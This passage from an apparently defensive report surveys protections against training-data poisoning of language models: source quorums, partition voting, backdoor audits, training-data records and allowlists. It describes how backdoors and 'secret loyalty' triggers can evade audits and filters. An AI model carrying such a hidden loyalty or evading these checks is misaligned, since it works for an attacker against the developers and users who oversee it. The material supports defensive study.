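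Requiring every source to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When only three of four sources taught the joke, the strict rule eliminated it. A quorum, which requires only a minimum number of sources to agree, preserved it. With a quorum of three, the joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers.

But a quorum also lets in harmful content if enough sources share it. In another test with a quorum of three, the model gave 1 bad answer out of 80 when one of the four sources contained bad medical advice, 13 when two did, and 36 when three did.

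The quorum therefore has to be larger than the number of sources an attacker controls, but no larger than the number of honest sources that carry the information:

sources the attacker controls < quorum ≤ honest sources with the information

Requiring a quorum of sources works badly for rare knowledge. If only a retired mechanic's blog describes how to repair a certain tractor, a quorum of two would delete the instructions, and a quorum of one would give no protection against poisoning. Local history and small languages have the same problem.

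New knowledge has the same problem, at least for a while, because a discovery usually appears in one place first. Waiting helps if other people check the discovery in the meantime, but many sites will repeat it without checking it.

The other major weakness is that sources repeat each other. A news agency's story may appear in 300 newspapers, and if the agency got it wrong, all 300 are wrong. In the three-source example, the risk rises from one in a million back to 1% if all three reprint the same agency's story. The Pravda network would easily meet a quorum of ten if the developer counted each domain as a separate source. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor can manufacture agreement by posing as several sources.

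The developer should therefore count sites with the same owner as one source and attribute a reprinted article to its original publisher. Deduplication finds close copies but can miss rewritten or translated articles. An allowlist helps because the developer can ask each publisher in advance which agencies and partners it uses.

Software also has to recognise when two sources agree in different words. When Narang and colleagues had two sources introduce their jokes with different labels, requiring strict agreement kept the joke in only 5 of 128 answers, while matching by meaning kept it in 111. Matching every claim in trillions of tokens by meaning would be far harder, and it still wouldn't catch a backdoor hidden in text whose claims are all true.

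Agreement between sources is more useful for choosing what to review than for deciding what to delete. If only one source gives a particular drug dose, a pharmacist should check it before training, but a tractor repair found in only one source can probably stay in the data.

### Voting between separately trained models

The methods described so far give no guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one for models that choose between fixed answers. The method splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. Poison in one group can corrupt only that group's model, so it can change only one vote.

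To see how much corruption the vote can survive, suppose the top answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The worst thing a corrupted group can do is switch its vote from the top answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* groups switch, the top answer has *a* − *r* votes and the runner-up has *b* + *r*. The top answer still wins if

*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, which means *r* < (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

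Suppose a developer divides its sources into 11 groups, and the models vote 8 to 3 that a command is safe to run. The gap is 5, so *r* must be less than 2.5.

| Corrupted groups | Votes for "safe" | Votes for "unsafe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Safe |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Safe |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Safe |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Unsafe |

The vote tolerates two corrupted groups, however much poison each contains. If the gap is even, the result can depend on how the system breaks ties, so Levine and Feizi fix a rule in advance. The guarantee is only that this much poison can't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

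Levine and Feizi assign each example to a group using a hash of its contents. That would be a mistake for an allowlist, because 250 poisoned pages from one website would be spread across all 11 groups. The developer should instead put all of a source's content in one group, along with any other sources that have the same owner or platform. A poisoned article could still swing the vote if newspapers in six groups reprinted it.

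The main drawback is that each model trains on much less data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. They used smaller models for smaller groups of images, so total training time fell.

| Number of groups | Correct answers | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
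|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the idea to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. But on a single processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would restore the speed but would require much more hardware.

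All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data. To cover it, a developer would have to pretrain a separate model for every group. With 11 equal groups, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would leave each model about 1.4 trillion, roughly what the Comma models had. The developer would then have to run all 11 models to generate each token. The product would be much weaker and take much more computation to run, so the method isn't practical for a whole frontier model today.

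Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker might poison the training data of a filter that protects the main model by labeling documents as clean or suspicious. If several small filters were each trained on different sources, the others could outvote a corrupted one. Voting could work for small systems like these because a filter has only two answers to choose from and needs far less training data than a chatbot.

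### Testing the finished model

If poisoned data gets through, tests of the finished model may still reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box tests, which examine only the model's answers, from white-box tests, which examine its internal workings. They think black-box tests are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. White-box tests can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but they are expensive for very large models, and an attacker may design a backdoor to evade them.

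Draganov and colleagues tried several black-box audits on their poisoned models. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Asking the model directly about its preferences worked better. Another model flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the researchers hid the behaviour behind a trigger.

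An audit is therefore good at finding behaviour that a model shows all the time, but passing one is weak evidence about behaviour that the model shows rarely. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing at every checkpoint. If the model changes suddenly after training on one vendor's data, the developer then knows to check that data. They also recommend monitoring the model in use and limiting what it can do, because they assume that some poison will escape every earlier check.

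### Keeping the training data for auditors

In Forethought's January 2026 research note comparing three levels of security at an AI company, Davidson argues that auditors have a better chance if they can see what the model trained on.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop anyone swapping the deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
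| Record all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

The note's main concern is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly works for whoever poisoned it. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to its successors once AI can do AI research as well as human experts. Davidson suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C and regards Plan B as at best a temporary measure. Without a complete record, an insider could add poisoned data that no filter examines, and auditors would have only the model to study.

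The note is rough by its own description, and it proposes experiments but reports none. One team would try to poison a model, and another would try to detect the poisoning, with and without access to the data. Until someone runs these experiments, nobody knows how much the record would improve an audit.

A record of the training data should still help. An auditor looking for a trigger could test the model on unusual phrases that recur in the data, starting with those from a single source. The developer can also apply next year's filters to this year's data. An attacker can design poison to evade the filters that exist when planting it, but can't change the stored copy to evade later ones.

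*Winter Soldier* shows a limit to searching for triggers this way. The secret prompt and response that Bouaziz and colleagues taught their models never appeared in the training data, so a search for them would have found nothing. However, the quality classifier flagged all the poisoned documents.

A company that trains frontier models can easily store the record, since 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes at about four bytes a token. It is harder to make sure that all data is recorded before it reaches the model, including synthetic text generated halfway through training. The note recommends extra caution with such text, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model might be able to tailor poison to that model.

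### Inspecting listed sources as closely as the rest

An allowlist makes most of these checks easier, though each keeps a weakness.

| Check | What a list improves | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Less text, so people can read more of what the filter flags | Poison that looks like the source's normal writing |
| Agreement between sources | Known owners and partners, so the developer can count origins | Facts that only one honest source reports |
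| Voting | Stable groups of related sources | Reprinted text, weaker models and the cost of running them |
| Tests of the model | A shorter record to search for possible triggers | Triggers that never appear in the data |

An allowlist also slows attackers down. Someone who has to gain an editor's trust or break into a publisher can't easily produce another 250,000 documents after the first batch fails. Each failed attempt gives the publisher and the developer a chance to notice the attack.

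Developers may try to save money by relaxing their checks on sources they have already approved, which could cancel much of the allowlist's benefit. Suppose an attack works if 250 poisoned documents get past the filter. If the filter catches 99.9% of poison from unknown sites, an attacker using those sites needs 250,000 documents. If the developer uses a looser setting for listed sites that catches only 90%, an attacker who gets into one needs 2,500, or 250 if the developer skips the filter for those sites.

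A developer can reasonably relax some filtering rules for trusted sources. A rule that rejects unusual formatting might discard half of a good technical manual, so the developer could switch it off for a publisher of manuals, but should keep the rules meant to detect poison.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking that filters still work by planting known bad samples that the filters should catch. The developer should put some of these samples among the pages from its most trusted sources, without telling the people who run the filters. If the samples get through, real poison from those sources could too.
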